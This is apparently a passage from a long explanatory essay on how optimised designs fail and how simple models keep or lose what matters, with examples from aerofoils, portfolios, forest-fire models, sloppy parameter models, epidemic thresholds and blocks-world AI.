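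Drela found similar problems with the RAE-2822, an aerofoil for faster aircraft. When he fixed its thickness at a single point, the optimiser cut drag by 40 per cent but thinned the rest of the section, where a jet's wing needs depth for its internal structure. When he replaced the thickness requirement with a limit on structural strain, the optimiser hollowed out the underside in front of the structure. This design had 37 per cent less drag than the original at Mach 0.74, the speed he had specified, but considerably more at lower speeds. Optimising for four speeds worked much better. Drela judged the result an attractive improvement, apart from the hollow, a rather thin trailing edge and a stronger tendency to pitch nose-down.

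None of the faults in the specification had been obvious beforehand. Drela found that optimisation moved the trial and error from the shape of the wing to the statement of the problem, much as Cook and colleagues kept adding rules to match drivers' routes. Drela still recommended optimisation when designers run out of ideas, since even an unusable optimum can suggest a direction for improvement.

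### Mean-variance portfolios

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money between risky assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and its variance. Let w be the list of amounts invested, μ the assets' expected returns above the risk-free rate, Σ the table of their variances and covariances, and γ the investor's dislike of risk. The investor maximises:

wᵀμ − (γ/2) wᵀΣw

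Setting the derivative to zero gives μ = γΣw, and so w = Σ⁻¹μ/γ. Changing γ scales every holding equally, so it doesn't affect the mix. For two assets with equal volatility and a correlation of ρ, the share of the first in the mix is:

w₁ = 1/2 + (1/2) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂)

Suppose that both assets have true excess returns of 5 per cent and a correlation of 0.95. The best mix is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 6 per cent, the factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is 39, so the first asset's share becomes 227 per cent and the second's −127 per cent. The negative share means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. With uncorrelated assets, the same mistake would move the mix only to 55 and 45 per cent.

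When two nearly identical assets have different expected returns, the formula treats the difference as a gain available at little risk. If each asset has a volatility of 20 per cent, the investor expects a return of 7.3 per cent but gets 5 per cent, the same as from any other mix of the two. The portfolio's volatility is 22.7 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for an equally weighted portfolio. The loss is smaller than the extreme weights suggest because the assets are such close substitutes, but this depends on their remaining so. If their correlation fell to 0.5, the optimised portfolio's volatility would rise to 39.5 per cent, while that of the equally weighted portfolio would fall to 17.3 per cent.

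With ten years of data, the estimated difference between these two returns has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so an error of at least 1 point is more likely than not.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio models, including several designed to cope with estimation error, with the rule of putting an equal share in every asset. None of the models was consistently better than this rule across seven datasets, whether judged by the Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, or the amount of trading required.

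An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), calculates that, with figures typical of American stocks, the basic mean-variance method would need over 3,000 months of data to beat splitting money equally among 25 assets, and over 6,000 months for 50 assets. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Errors in estimating expected returns did much more damage than errors in estimating covariances. Banning negative holdings improved performance modestly and greatly reduced trading.

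The 6,000-month figure is now popularly cited to show the power of simple rules. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a version in which investors can switch to optimisation in the year 2500, and warns that the academic research is less clear-cut. DeMiguel and colleagues said they were using equal shares as a benchmark, not recommending them. They expected optimisation to do better when there are few assets, the data record is long and the best portfolio is far superior to an equal split.

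Optimisation also did better on later data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equally weighted portfolio on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat it on some of them than in the original study. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios after trading costs for two of the datasets.

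| Assets | Mean-variance, chosen with hindsight | Mean-variance, from the previous ten years | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US industries and the US market | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 24 US portfolios, mostly grouped by company size and value | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Even the mean-variance method's success in the second row depends on the measure, since its certainty-equivalent return there was lower than that of equal shares. The strategy that most often beat equal shares on the Sharpe ratio gives each asset an equal share of the risk. This strategy is closely related to equal shares, and its advantage was usually small.

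The choice of datasets can also affect these comparisons. Li argues that using only a few datasets risks selection bias, and uses many to test 13 rules that researchers had claimed were better than equal shares. Another paper, *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, notes that how well the early remedies for estimation error perform depends on the sample size. So the evidence supports using equal shares as a benchmark that an optimised portfolio should beat on new data, but doesn't show that they are the best choice.

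### Highly optimized tolerance

Some optimised designs handle a wide range of disturbances but fail badly when a different kind occurs. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle named this combination *highly optimized tolerance* and illustrated it with a model of forest fires.

The forest is a grid in which each square is empty or holds a tree. A spark that lands on a tree burns every tree connected to it, and the aim is to keep as many trees as possible. A forest planted at random must be fairly sparse, because once trees fill more than about 59 per cent of a large grid, a single connected cluster spans it. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by planting densely and leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. The best designs concentrate these firebreaks where sparks are common.

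Simple arithmetic shows the effect in a forest that is a single row of trees. Suppose the row has 20,000 trees, one spark lands each season, and 99 per cent of sparks land in the western half. Each spark burns the whole block between two firebreaks, and each firebreak replaces one tree. If each tree has a chance p of being hit by a spark in a season, a forest divided into blocks of L trees loses a fraction 1/L of its trees to firebreaks and an expected fraction pL to fire. The total loss is lowest when L = 1/√p, which is about 100 trees in the western half and 1,000 in the eastern half. The table also includes a forest with evenly spaced firebreaks and one with a maximum block size.

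| Layout | Firebreaks | Average loss, 99% of sparks in the west | Average loss, 99% of sparks in the east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected sparks | 110 | 109 | 991 |
| Evenly spaced | 110 | 182 | 182 |
| Tuned, but no block over 500 trees | 120 | 104 | 496 |

The tuned forest loses 40 per cent fewer trees than the evenly spaced one if the sparks land as expected, but over five times as many if the sparks move east. This risk would not show in its record, because years of small western fires would look like proof of good design. Carlson and Doyle also found that designs like this are very sensitive to flaws, such as a gap in a firebreak, and that their fire sizes have a heavy tail. Most fires stay within small blocks, but occasionally a spark lands in one of the large blocks that were not worth dividing.

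They suggested that this trade-off explains heavy-tailed failures in many engineered and biological systems. The forest model shows that optimisation can produce such failures, but not that it caused them in any particular system. Other mechanisms also produce heavy tails.

A structure optimised for one load can deform far more under a much smaller load it wasn't designed for. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimised a truss, a frame of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under one planned load for a given total weight. A stray load just 1 per cent as large, applied elsewhere, could produce 17 times the compliance, a measure of how much the frame gives way. The optimiser had left out bars that resist only stray loads because they add no stiffness under the planned one.

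### What protection costs

All the remedies give up some performance under the expected conditions, and each relies on its own assumptions.

| Remedy | Cost | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise for several conditions | Worse performance at any single condition, and more computing | The chosen conditions are close enough together and cover those that will occur |
| Robust optimisation | Under 1% of the objective in NETLIB, much more for the antenna | The true data lie within the uncertainty set |
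| Regularisation (penalising extreme solutions) | Gains from real differences that look like errors | Moderate solutions are safer, and the penalty is about the right size |
| Slack | Material or capacity that usually sits idle | Someone knows what is likely to run short |

Optimising for several conditions means deciding how much weight to give each one, and Drela found that these weights were hard to choose without previous experience. Another option is to optimise for one condition and set a minimum standard for the others. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* reports that limiting drag at a second speed produced a low-drag aerofoil without the usual drag increase at lower speeds. Such a limit is easier to justify than a weight because a designer can often say how much drag would be unacceptable, but it controls drag only at the speeds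 the designer specifies.

Robust optimisation avoids sampling individual conditions, but someone must choose the uncertainty set. If the set is too small, the design may fail in conditions outside it, and if it is too large, the design sacrifices more performance than necessary. Ignoring unlikely combinations of errors reduces this sacrifice, as in the antenna. If the errors are normally distributed, a margin of 5.24 standard deviations keeps the chance of breaking a constraint below about one in a million. But Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend this approach only when there is strong reason to believe that errors are random and that very large ones are extremely rare. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the same margin could allow far more violations. The basic method also assumes that people must fix every decision in advance, so it can be too cautious when they could adjust the plan later.

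A designer can use regularisation without listing the possible disturbances. In the two-asset example, an investor could penalise large holdings by treating each asset's variance as 90 per cent higher than estimated and leaving the covariance unchanged. This lowers the effective correlation from 0.95 to 0.5. The table compares the resulting Sharpe ratios when the estimate of 6 per cent is wrong and when it is right.

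| Method | Shares | Sharpe ratio if both assets earn 5% | Sharpe ratio if the first earns 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 227% and −127% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| No negative holdings | 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Penalty on large holdings | 64% and 36% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Equal shares | 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The unrestricted portfolio is the best of the four if the estimate is right and the worst if it is wrong. The penalty protects the investor if the estimated difference is false, but gives up most of the benefit if it is real. How strong the penalty should be depends on how reliable the estimates are, which the investor also has to estimate.

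Slack is the oldest remedy. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that engineers designing a railway bridge may thicken its parts by 30 to 50 per cent to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. The same slack can absorb many different surprises. Four spare machine hours help whether a delay comes from a slow machine, a late delivery or an absent worker, and nobody has to predict which. Slack may also reduce normal performance only slightly. In the row forest, limiting eastern blocks to 500 trees replaces 10 trees with firebreaks but saves 5 trees a season from fire, a net reduction of 5 trees. It also halves the loss if the sparks move east.

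Extra material does little good in the wrong place. Making every bar of the optimised truss 50 per cent heavier would reduce its compliance by only a third, so a small stray load could still produce about 11 times the original compliance under the planned load. The robust version redistributes the same weight so that its compliance is 0.2 per cent higher under the planned load and hardly rises under stray loads up to a tenth as large.

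## How a simple model can keep what matters

Simple models succeed when large changes to the details have hardly any effect. Someone who has measured how fast one drop of dye spreads through still water can predict how the next drop will spread without knowing the shape of a water molecule. By contrast, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's optimised antenna failed because tiny errors in its amplifiers had enormous effects.

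A good simple model keeps the quantities that strongly affect what someone wants to know and omits those that hardly affect it. These quantities depend on the question, so a model that suits one question about a system may omit quantities that matter for another.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

Suppose a sample contains two radioactive substances, and a detector picks up only their combined radiation. After t hours it reads:

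y = e^(−t) + e^(−1.2t)

The two decay rates are 1 and 1.2 per hour. Raising both by 0.1 lowers the reading by up to 3.2 per cent of its starting level. Raising the slower rate by 0.1 and lowering the faster one by 0.1 changes the reading by at most 0.2 per cent of that level, because the two changes nearly cancel. Combinations of parameters that strongly affect the observations, like the sum of these rates, are called *stiff directions*, and those that hardly affect them, like the difference between the rates, are called *sloppy directions*.

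The *Fisher information matrix* measures how clearly the data would reveal a small change in any combination of parameters. For measurements with independent, normally distributed errors, its entries are:

gᵢⱼ = Σₖ (1/σₖ²) × (∂yₖ/∂θᵢ) × (∂yₖ/∂θⱼ)

Here yₖ is the model's prediction for measurement k, σₖ is that measurement's standard error, and θᵢ and θⱼ are two of the parameters. For models that predict probabilities, the general formula is gᵢⱼ = −E[∂² log P(data | θ)/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ].

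Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters and has an eigenvalue, λ. Moving the parameters a small distance ε along an eigenvector shifts the predictions by ε√λ standard errors in total. Stiff directions therefore have large eigenvalues, and sloppy directions have small ones. If one eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another, measuring its combination of parameters equally well takes 10,000 times as much data.

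### Hopping particles

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) uses this matrix to show how a simple law can emerge from a more complicated process. In its example, particles all start at one site in a long row. At each time step, a particle stays put or hops up to three sites left or right. The model has seven parameters, the probabilities of these seven outcomes, and each equals 1/7. The data are the numbers of particles at each site at a later time.

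After one step, the share of particles at each site equals the probability of the move that leads there. Each measurement gives one parameter, so all seven eigenvalues equal 1 and no simpler model would be adequate.

After two steps, a particle two sites to the right may have hopped two sites and then stayed put, hopped one site twice, or hopped three sites and come back one, so each measurement now depends on several parameters. The eigenvalues are 2.73, 0.82, 0.19, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04, and the largest is 64 times the smallest. By seven steps they span many orders of magnitude.

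After a large number of steps t, the nth eigenvalue, counting from n = 0, is proportional to t^(3/2 − n).

| What the combination of parameters changes | Eigenvalue proportional to | After 100 times as many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles (creation or loss) | t^1.5 | 1,000 times larger |
| Average movement (drift) | t^0.5 | 10 times larger |
| Spread (diffusion) | t^−0.5 | 10 times smaller |
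| Lopsidedness (skew) | t^−1.5 | 1,000 times smaller |
| Weight of the tails (kurtosis) | t^−2.5 | 100,000 times smaller |

The top three rows are the three terms of the standard equation for diffusion, in which ρ is the density of particles, D the diffusion constant, v the drift and R the rate of particle creation:

∂ρ/∂t = D ∂²ρ/∂x² − v ∂ρ/∂x + Rρ

If particles neither appear nor disappear, R is zero and drift dominates. If there is no drift either, diffusion dominates. The list can stop at diffusion because random movement always causes some spread, and at late times the spread is much easier to see than the skew or any later term.

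After many steps, particles that hop by different rules can spread out in almost the same way. Suppose particles of one kind hop one site at every step, left or right with equal probability. Particles of another kind stay put three times out of four and otherwise hop two sites, also left or right with equal probability. Both kinds move an average of 0 sites per step, with a variance of 1. After one step, three-quarters of the second kind and none of the first are still at the start. After 100 steps, 72.9 per cent of the first kind and 73.0 per cent of the second are within ten sites of the start.

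*The Telephone Theorem* describes a similar loss when people whisper a message down a line. Each person can lose information about the original message but cannot restore it, so a long line preserves only the information that people pass on almost perfectly. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of reversing a yes-or-no answer, the tenth person has the right answer 67 per cent of the time and the fiftieth has it barely more than half the time.

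### Magnets at the critical point

Diffusion is simple because the random hops average out. But in a magnet at its critical temperature, above which it loses its magnetism, fluctuations remain large on every scale because neighbouring atoms line up in patches of every size.

The *Ising model* represents a magnet as a grid of "spins", each pointing up or down and influenced by its neighbours. Machta and colleagues gave it 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and the rest for the influence of spins at various nearby positions. They simulated a 64-by-64 grid at the critical temperature, then observed the same simulated magnet more and more coarsely. They first ignored half of the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remaining spins at each later stage.

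Ignoring spins can only discard information, so no eigenvalue could rise. Two hardly fell, while the rest shrank by a roughly constant factor at each stage. Those two correspond to the magnet's distance from its critical temperature and the external magnetic field. The *renormalisation group*, physicists' established method for working out which features of a theory matter on larger scales, picks out the same two quantities.

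The Ising model also describes density fluctuations near the critical point of a liquid and its vapour, and fluctuations in mixtures of two liquids that are about to separate. These materials have little in common at the molecular scale. But according to the 2013 paper, the usual version of the model, in which only nearest neighbours interact, describes even a magnet poorly when every spin is visible.

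### The same pattern in other sciences

Machta and colleagues compared these results with models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells. In each model, the eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, of which the graph showed ten. Measuring the sloppiest parameter combination shown would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) adds examples including power grids, combustion, body clocks and the oxidation of meat.

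The eigenvalues depend partly on how people write a model down. For example, recording a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes them without changing any prediction. Quinn and colleagues therefore also measured how far each model's predictions could move in different directions before the parameters reached their limits. Like the eigenvalues, these ranges were uneven, with a few wide ones and many extremely narrow ones.

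Part of the explanation is that most models make smooth predictions. Suppose a model's prediction at time t is a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, with no coefficient larger than 1 in magnitude, and the experiment runs from t = −0.5 to t = 0.5. All the terms from t¹⁰ onwards add up to at most 0.002. The first ten coefficients are therefore enough to describe the curve to that accuracy, whether the model has 20 parameters or 2,000. The argument fails for predictions that jump or change abruptly.

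This result is about models, which may be simpler than the systems they represent. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, ask whether scientists choose subjects where they can already see patterns. If so, the models in these comparisons are a biased sample, and scientists might never have tried to model a system in which hundreds of details all mattered.

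### When the details matter again

A reduced model of this kind works for observations that are large and slow compared with the details it omits. Neither the hopping model nor the Ising model was sloppy when observed at its finest scale, and Machta and colleagues do not expect sloppiness in experiments that measure one parameter at a time. They also warn that many sciences lack the clear gap that physics has between the scale of the mechanism and the scale of the observations. Models in those sciences can still be sloppy, but nobody has a way to derive simpler versions as systematically as in physics.

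Transtrum and colleagues state that poorly known parameters do little harm to a new prediction if it depends on the same stiff combinations as the old data. The radioactive sample shows what happens when it depends on different ones. A model in which both substances decay at a rate of 1.1 fits the early readings to within 0.2 per cent of the starting level, but after ten hours it underestimates the remaining radiation by 35 per cent. Very little radiation is left by then, so the error matters only if someone needs to know exactly how much.

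Interventions can also make a sloppy detail important, because drugs act on particular proteins and mutations on particular genes. As with the dyed peaches, a model that reproduces a cell's usual response may not predict what happens when a drug blocks one reaction.

Fitting a model to observations of the whole system can give better predictions than measuring each parameter separately, even though the fit leaves every individual parameter uncertain. Transtrum and colleagues point out that separate measurements can fail if even one relevant parameter remains unknown, because the prediction may depend heavily on it. In the radioactive sample, knowing the sum of the rates is more useful for predicting the early readings than knowing one rate exactly and the other hardly at all.

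### Sloppy parameters can still be measurable

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) argue in *Sloppy models can be identifiable* that a sloppy model's parameters can still be estimated in some cases, although some biologists had taken sloppiness to mean that they could not. A model is *structurally identifiable* if perfect data would determine its parameters, and *practically identifiable* if real, noisy data determine them with reasonable confidence. All six of the sloppy biological models they examined were structurally identifiable, at least among parameter values close to the right ones.

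Practical identifiability depended on the experiment. One model described a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. Its eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude with 56 measurements of only the first and last substances in the chain, but about six when the same number of measurements was spread over all 14 substances. In a model of ethanol production, 30 well-timed samples gave more information about the parameters that were hardest to identify than 60 evenly spaced ones.

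Chis and colleagues then used the chain model to design further experiments. With one of these designs, the margins of error averaged 4.7 per cent and none exceeded 10.5 per cent. The model was still sloppy, because sloppiness depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Halving the uncertainty in every direction makes every parameter estimate more precise but leaves that ratio unchanged.

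Reducing sloppiness is therefore a poor goal for an experiment. For a network of six genes, the design that minimised sloppiness left an average margin of error of 22.8 per cent. Another design with the same maximum cost left an average margin of 16.9 per cent, although the ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues was about 24 times greater.

These calculations used simulated data and assumed that the model's equations were right. Quinn and colleagues suspect that most models of cells are approximations whose parameters partly stand in for processes the model omits. Measuring such parameters precisely may only expose flaws in the model that don't affect its predictions of the cell's overall behaviour. Someone who only wants to predict that behaviour has good reason to skip the measurements, but someone designing a drug may need to know about those flaws.

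### Finding the simpler model

Knowing that a model has sloppy directions does not by itself produce a simpler one. Deleting the parameter that seems least important may not work, because a sloppy direction usually mixes many parameters. The *manifold boundary approximation method*, which Transtrum and colleagues describe, removes one combination at a time:

1. Find the combination of parameters that affects the predictions least.
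2. Keep changing the parameters along that direction, adjusting the course on the way, until some of them approach an extreme such as zero or infinity.
3. Work out what the equations become at that extreme. The result is a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Fit the new model to the behaviour of the original, then repeat for as long as the fit remains good enough.

For example, many models of cells include reactions whose speed is:

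k[A][B] / (K + [A])

Here [A] and [B] are concentrations, and k and K are parameters. If k and K both grow towards infinity while their ratio stays fixed, the speed becomes (k/K)[A][B], and the single parameter k/K replaces k and K. When K is 100 times [A], the simpler formula is only 1 per cent too high. If an experiment raises [A] until it equals K, the simpler formula gives twice the speed that the original formula gives. The simplification is therefore safe over the range of the data that justified it, but may not be safe elsewhere.

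Transtrum and colleagues report using the method to reduce a model of how cells respond to a growth factor from 29 equations and 48 parameters to 6 equations and 12 parameters. The smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions. Its parameters are explicit combinations of the original ones. One combines seven of them, so a biologist can still see which part of the smaller model would be affected by a change to any of the seven.

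The method can also find simplifications that experts' usual rules miss. Engineers often simplify models of electricity generators by removing the fastest processes. Quinn and colleagues explain that for disturbances lasting a few seconds, which fall between the generator's fastest and slowest processes, the method instead keeps a mixture of fast and slow behaviour. However, it only finds simpler models at the extremes of a parameter's range, so it can miss simplifications in the middle. For example, if the influence between two spins can be positive or negative, the natural simplification is to set it to zero.

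### Why an unrealistic model can explain

Philosophers disagree about how a model that looks nothing like a real system can explain it. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a model of a fluid in which identical particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide. No real fluid is built this way, but the model reproduces how fluids flow through a pipe. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation comes from showing that the differences between the model and real fluids don't matter, because both belong to a large class of systems that behave alike on large scales. They deny that the model explains the flow by sharing the relevant features of a fluid.

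Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this account may be no different from the one it rejects, since belonging to the same class seems to be a shared feature. He also objected that the relationship is symmetric. If the particles on the grid explain the fluid because both belong to the same class, it is unclear why the fluid does not also explain the particles.

Lange's first objection seems right about the two kinds of hopping particle, which spread alike because their hops have the same average and variance. But a list of the features they share would not have shown that the average and variance were enough. Showing that requires calculating what happens to all the other features, and Batterman and Rice were right to treat this calculation as a necessary part of the explanation.

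### Concepts that survive heavy use

A diffusion constant measured in one experiment can predict the result of many others. Some exact concepts are reliable even when someone searches hard for a way around them. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the right mathematical formulation of such a concept its "true name". He wants to find true names for ideas like goals and agency, and disputes the common view that every proxy must eventually fail under optimisation.

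His example is an electronic device that might leak secrets by radio. An engineer could check that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device. But suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the strength of the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who hears nothing knows that the internal signal was 0. *Mutual information* measures any kind of statistical dependence between two quantities:

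I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here the radio signal carries 0.92 bits of information about the internal signal, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify it. If it carried none, the eavesdropper could learn nothing about the internal signal from the radio signal alone, however they analysed it.

Critics replied that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero, since even two fair coins tossed three times each will often appear related. This objection is weak because engineers can work to a tolerance, for example by adding more shielding. By the 2e bound, a proxy also doesn't have to be exact if it is nearly right everywhere.

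A more serious difficulty is choosing the right quantities to apply the concept to. Suppose a secret bit is 0 or 1, the device's power use is high or low at random, and the radio signal shows only whether the two match. Neither the radio signal nor the power use alone has any mutual information with the secret, but anyone who observes both can work it out. The engineer therefore has to identify and include everything an eavesdropper could observe, because no definition can specify what those things are.

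Others object that living things, economies and human values are too messy to have true names. Wentworth answers that a subject always looks messy to people who have not yet found the right concepts, so looking messy is weak evidence that it is messy. As a student he thought biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he had been wrong. He also argues that a simple mechanism can produce a complicated result. The value of a nail depends on countless uses, but a competitive market in which makers have reputations to protect tends to produce valuable nails. A critic replied that this would stop working if a manufacturer became clever enough to fool buyers. Wentworth responded that economists can state the conditions under which markets work, so they can say when to expect failure.

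That is an advantage over a proxy supported only by a good record. Wentworth's general claim, though, is hard to test, because someone can always say that the right concept hasn't been found yet. He suggests that repeated failure by many capable people with strong incentives would count against it. With human values, there may also be no single target for an exact concept to describe, as Rittel and Webber argued about social policy. Even one person's preferences can contradict each other.

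One way to check a newly defined quantity is to test whether it has a consistent relationship with other quantities. Force, mass and acceleration each began as a rough intuition, and people came to trust the exact versions partly because experiments kept confirming that force equals mass times acceleration. A quantity that takes part in no such relationship may be only a convenient summary of the data used to define it.

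### Building a toy model

A *toy model* is a deliberately simple model for understanding one effect. The spherical cow of the physicist's joke is a good toy model of heat loss, because an animal's heat loss depends mainly on its size. A sphere with eight times the mass of another has four times the surface, and so half as much surface per kilogram from which to lose heat.

The modeller should first write down the question and how accurate the answer must be, then change a detail that the model treats as unimportant. For example, if the model treats an animal as a sphere, replacing the sphere with a cylinder of the same volume, three times as long as it is wide, adds 28 per cent to the surface area. An animal of the same proportions with eight times the mass still has four times the surface area. The sphere is therefore adequate for comparing large and small animals of similar shape, but not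 for estimating one cow's heat loss to within 10 per cent. It also cannot explain why a cat curls up in the cold, because it leaves out the cat's change of shape.

If even the toy model is too hard to understand, the physicist Max Tegmark's advice, which Liu repeats in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, is to keep moving to simpler problems until one begins to make sense. Getting back to the real problem is harder, because a result from a toy model may not carry over, or may carry over for a different reason. Liu suggests building a series of models between the toy and the real system, changing one feature at a time. If the toy and the real system behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step in the series, and finding that step shows which feature is responsible.

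One of Liu's students was studying an effect in an AI image generator trained on thousands of pictures. The student reproduced the effect in a toy version with a small network and two-dimensional data, but nobody could tell whether it had the same cause, since both the network and the data had changed. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting the data to ten images, one from each category. In another project, a student tried without success to make simple data behave like real data, until the team noticed that the real data had a setting that could make them simpler. Modellers who start with the real system and simplify it know that the effect is present at the start, so they can remove one feature at a time and see when it disappears.

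## How a simple model loses what matters

The two kinds of hopping particle spread alike because, after many steps, only the average and variance of their hops matter much. In other systems, differences between the parts keep affecting the result, so a model that replaces varied parts with an average one can be badly wrong even if the average is exactly right.

### When averages mislead

The power available from wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. Suppose the wind at a site blows at 4 metres per second half of the time and at 12 the other half. Its average speed is 8, and 8 cubed is 512, but the average of the two cubes, 64 and 1,728, is 896. An engineer who used the average speed would underestimate the energy available at the site by 43 per cent.

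For a smooth function f of a quantity with mean μ and variance σ²:

average of f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ)σ²

Here f″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. For this wind, f″ is 48 and the variance is 16, so the correction is half their product, 384, which is exactly the missing amount. If f is a straight line, the error is zero, and it is small if the values vary little. With speeds of 7 and 9 instead of 4 and 12, the engineer's estimate would be less than 5 per cent too low.

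This correction assumes that the variation stays the same. In an epidemic it changes, because the people who catch a disease most easily tend to catch it first.

### The herd-immunity threshold

The *reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Suppose it is 2.5, a common early estimate for covid-19. If everyone is equally susceptible, then once 60 per cent of people are immune, each case infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other person and the epidemic stops growing. This 60 per cent is the *herd-immunity threshold*.

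Now suppose that susceptibility varies. Let x be a person's susceptibility, with an average of 1, and let Λ be the exposure that an average person has had so far. Someone with susceptibility x has escaped infection with probability e^(−xΛ). Epidemiologists often describe such variation with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that cannot be negative. If its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1, then:

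share of people still uninfected = 1/(1 + Λ)

average susceptibility of those people = 1/(1 + Λ)

Each case now infects 2.5/(1 + Λ)² others, because fewer people remain to infect and those who remain are harder to infect. This number falls to 1 when 1 + Λ reaches 1.58. At that point 63 per cent of people are still uninfected, so the threshold is only 37 per cent.

Gabriela Gomes and colleagues give the general formula in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity threshold*, which they first circulated in May 2020:

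threshold = 1 − (1/R₀)^(1/(1 + CV²))

CV is the coefficient of variation. If people differ in how many others they meet, rather than in how easily they catch the disease, the effect is stronger and 2CV² replaces CV² in the formula. People with many contacts are likely both to catch the disease early and to pass it on, so their immunity prevents more infections. The table gives thresholds for an R₀ of 2.5.

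| Coefficient of variation | Susceptibility varies | Exposure varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 46% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% |

These lower thresholds apply only to immunity acquired through infection. A vaccination programme that picks people at random does not reach the most susceptible first, so it would still have to immunise 60 per cent.

### How the low thresholds fared

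The mathematics is sound, and people do differ, but it was hard to find out by how much. In 2020 Aguas and colleagues, including Gomes, fitted models of this kind to the first waves in several European countries. Their paper, *Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics*, put the thresholds at around 10 to 20 per cent. If that was right, some badly hit places had already reached herd immunity or were close to it.

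These estimates fitted later waves poorly. Imperial College London's REACT-2 survey found antibodies in about 13 per cent of Londoners by July 2020, yet in January 2021 the city's hospitals had more covid patients than at the spring peak. The more transmissible variant that had arrived by then explains only part of this. With an R₀ of 2.5 and a threshold of 15 per cent, a case in a city with 13 per cent immune would infect about 1.1 others if everyone lived normally. A variant that spread 50 per cent more easily would raise that to 1.7 and the threshold to 21 per cent. But restrictions and caution had cut Londoners' contacts substantially, so a wave of that size is hard to reconcile with a low threshold.

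The estimates came out low partly because deaths in a first wave can fall for more than one reason. The most susceptible people may already be immune, or people may be avoiding each other. Models that attribute different shares of the fall to each cause can fit the same curve about equally well, so the split between the causes is a sloppy direction. Fits that attribute too much of the fall to immunity produce a threshold that is too low.

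The models also treated each person's level of exposure as permanent. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021) argued in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic, not herd immunity* that much of it is temporary. Someone who meets many people in March may meet few in October, while someone else meets more. Many of the people most exposed in autumn were therefore not infected in the first wave, and the protection that wave gave the population fades as people's habits change.

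Gomes and colleagues kept using the approach. The 2022 published version of their paper fits deaths in England and Scotland up to November 2021 and reports similar estimates of variation whether the data cover one wave or two. The 60 per cent figure did not hold up well either. It assumes that immunity lasts and that the virus doesn't change, but covid kept spreading after most people in England had some immunity.

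The model with varied people was more realistic than the one with identical people, but its answer depended heavily on an added parameter that the data did little to constrain. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to checking how a model's results depend on its inputs, describes a related problem in which errors in uncertain parameters accumulate as a model grows, so efforts to make it more accurate can make it more fragile. It would have been better in 2020 to use the formula to show that the threshold could lie anywhere from perhaps 20 to 60 per cent, which was a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

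### Blocks worlds

A simplification can also remove the part of a problem that makes it hard. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many AI researchers worked on *blocks worlds*, in which a program reasons about a few blocks on a table. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for instance, could follow typed English instructions to move simulated blocks and answer questions about what it had done.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, complained in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that researchers in this tradition did the abstraction themselves. His example was a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging out of reach. A program can solve this puzzle if someone tells it that people can sit on chairs and stand on them. But whoever supplies those two facts has already picked the chair out of a cluttered view, ignored its colour and the pattern on its seat, and judged which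 of its many properties matter. Brooks thought this was the difficult part of intelligence, and that once people had done it, the program had little left to do except search through combinations of facts.

Blocks worlds also allow shortcuts that don't work elsewhere. A program can rearrange any number of blocks by first moving every block that has to move onto the table, then building the new towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so the plan takes at most twice the minimum number of moves. This works only because the table always has room. A warehouse manager whose aisles are full because space costs money could not use the same method.

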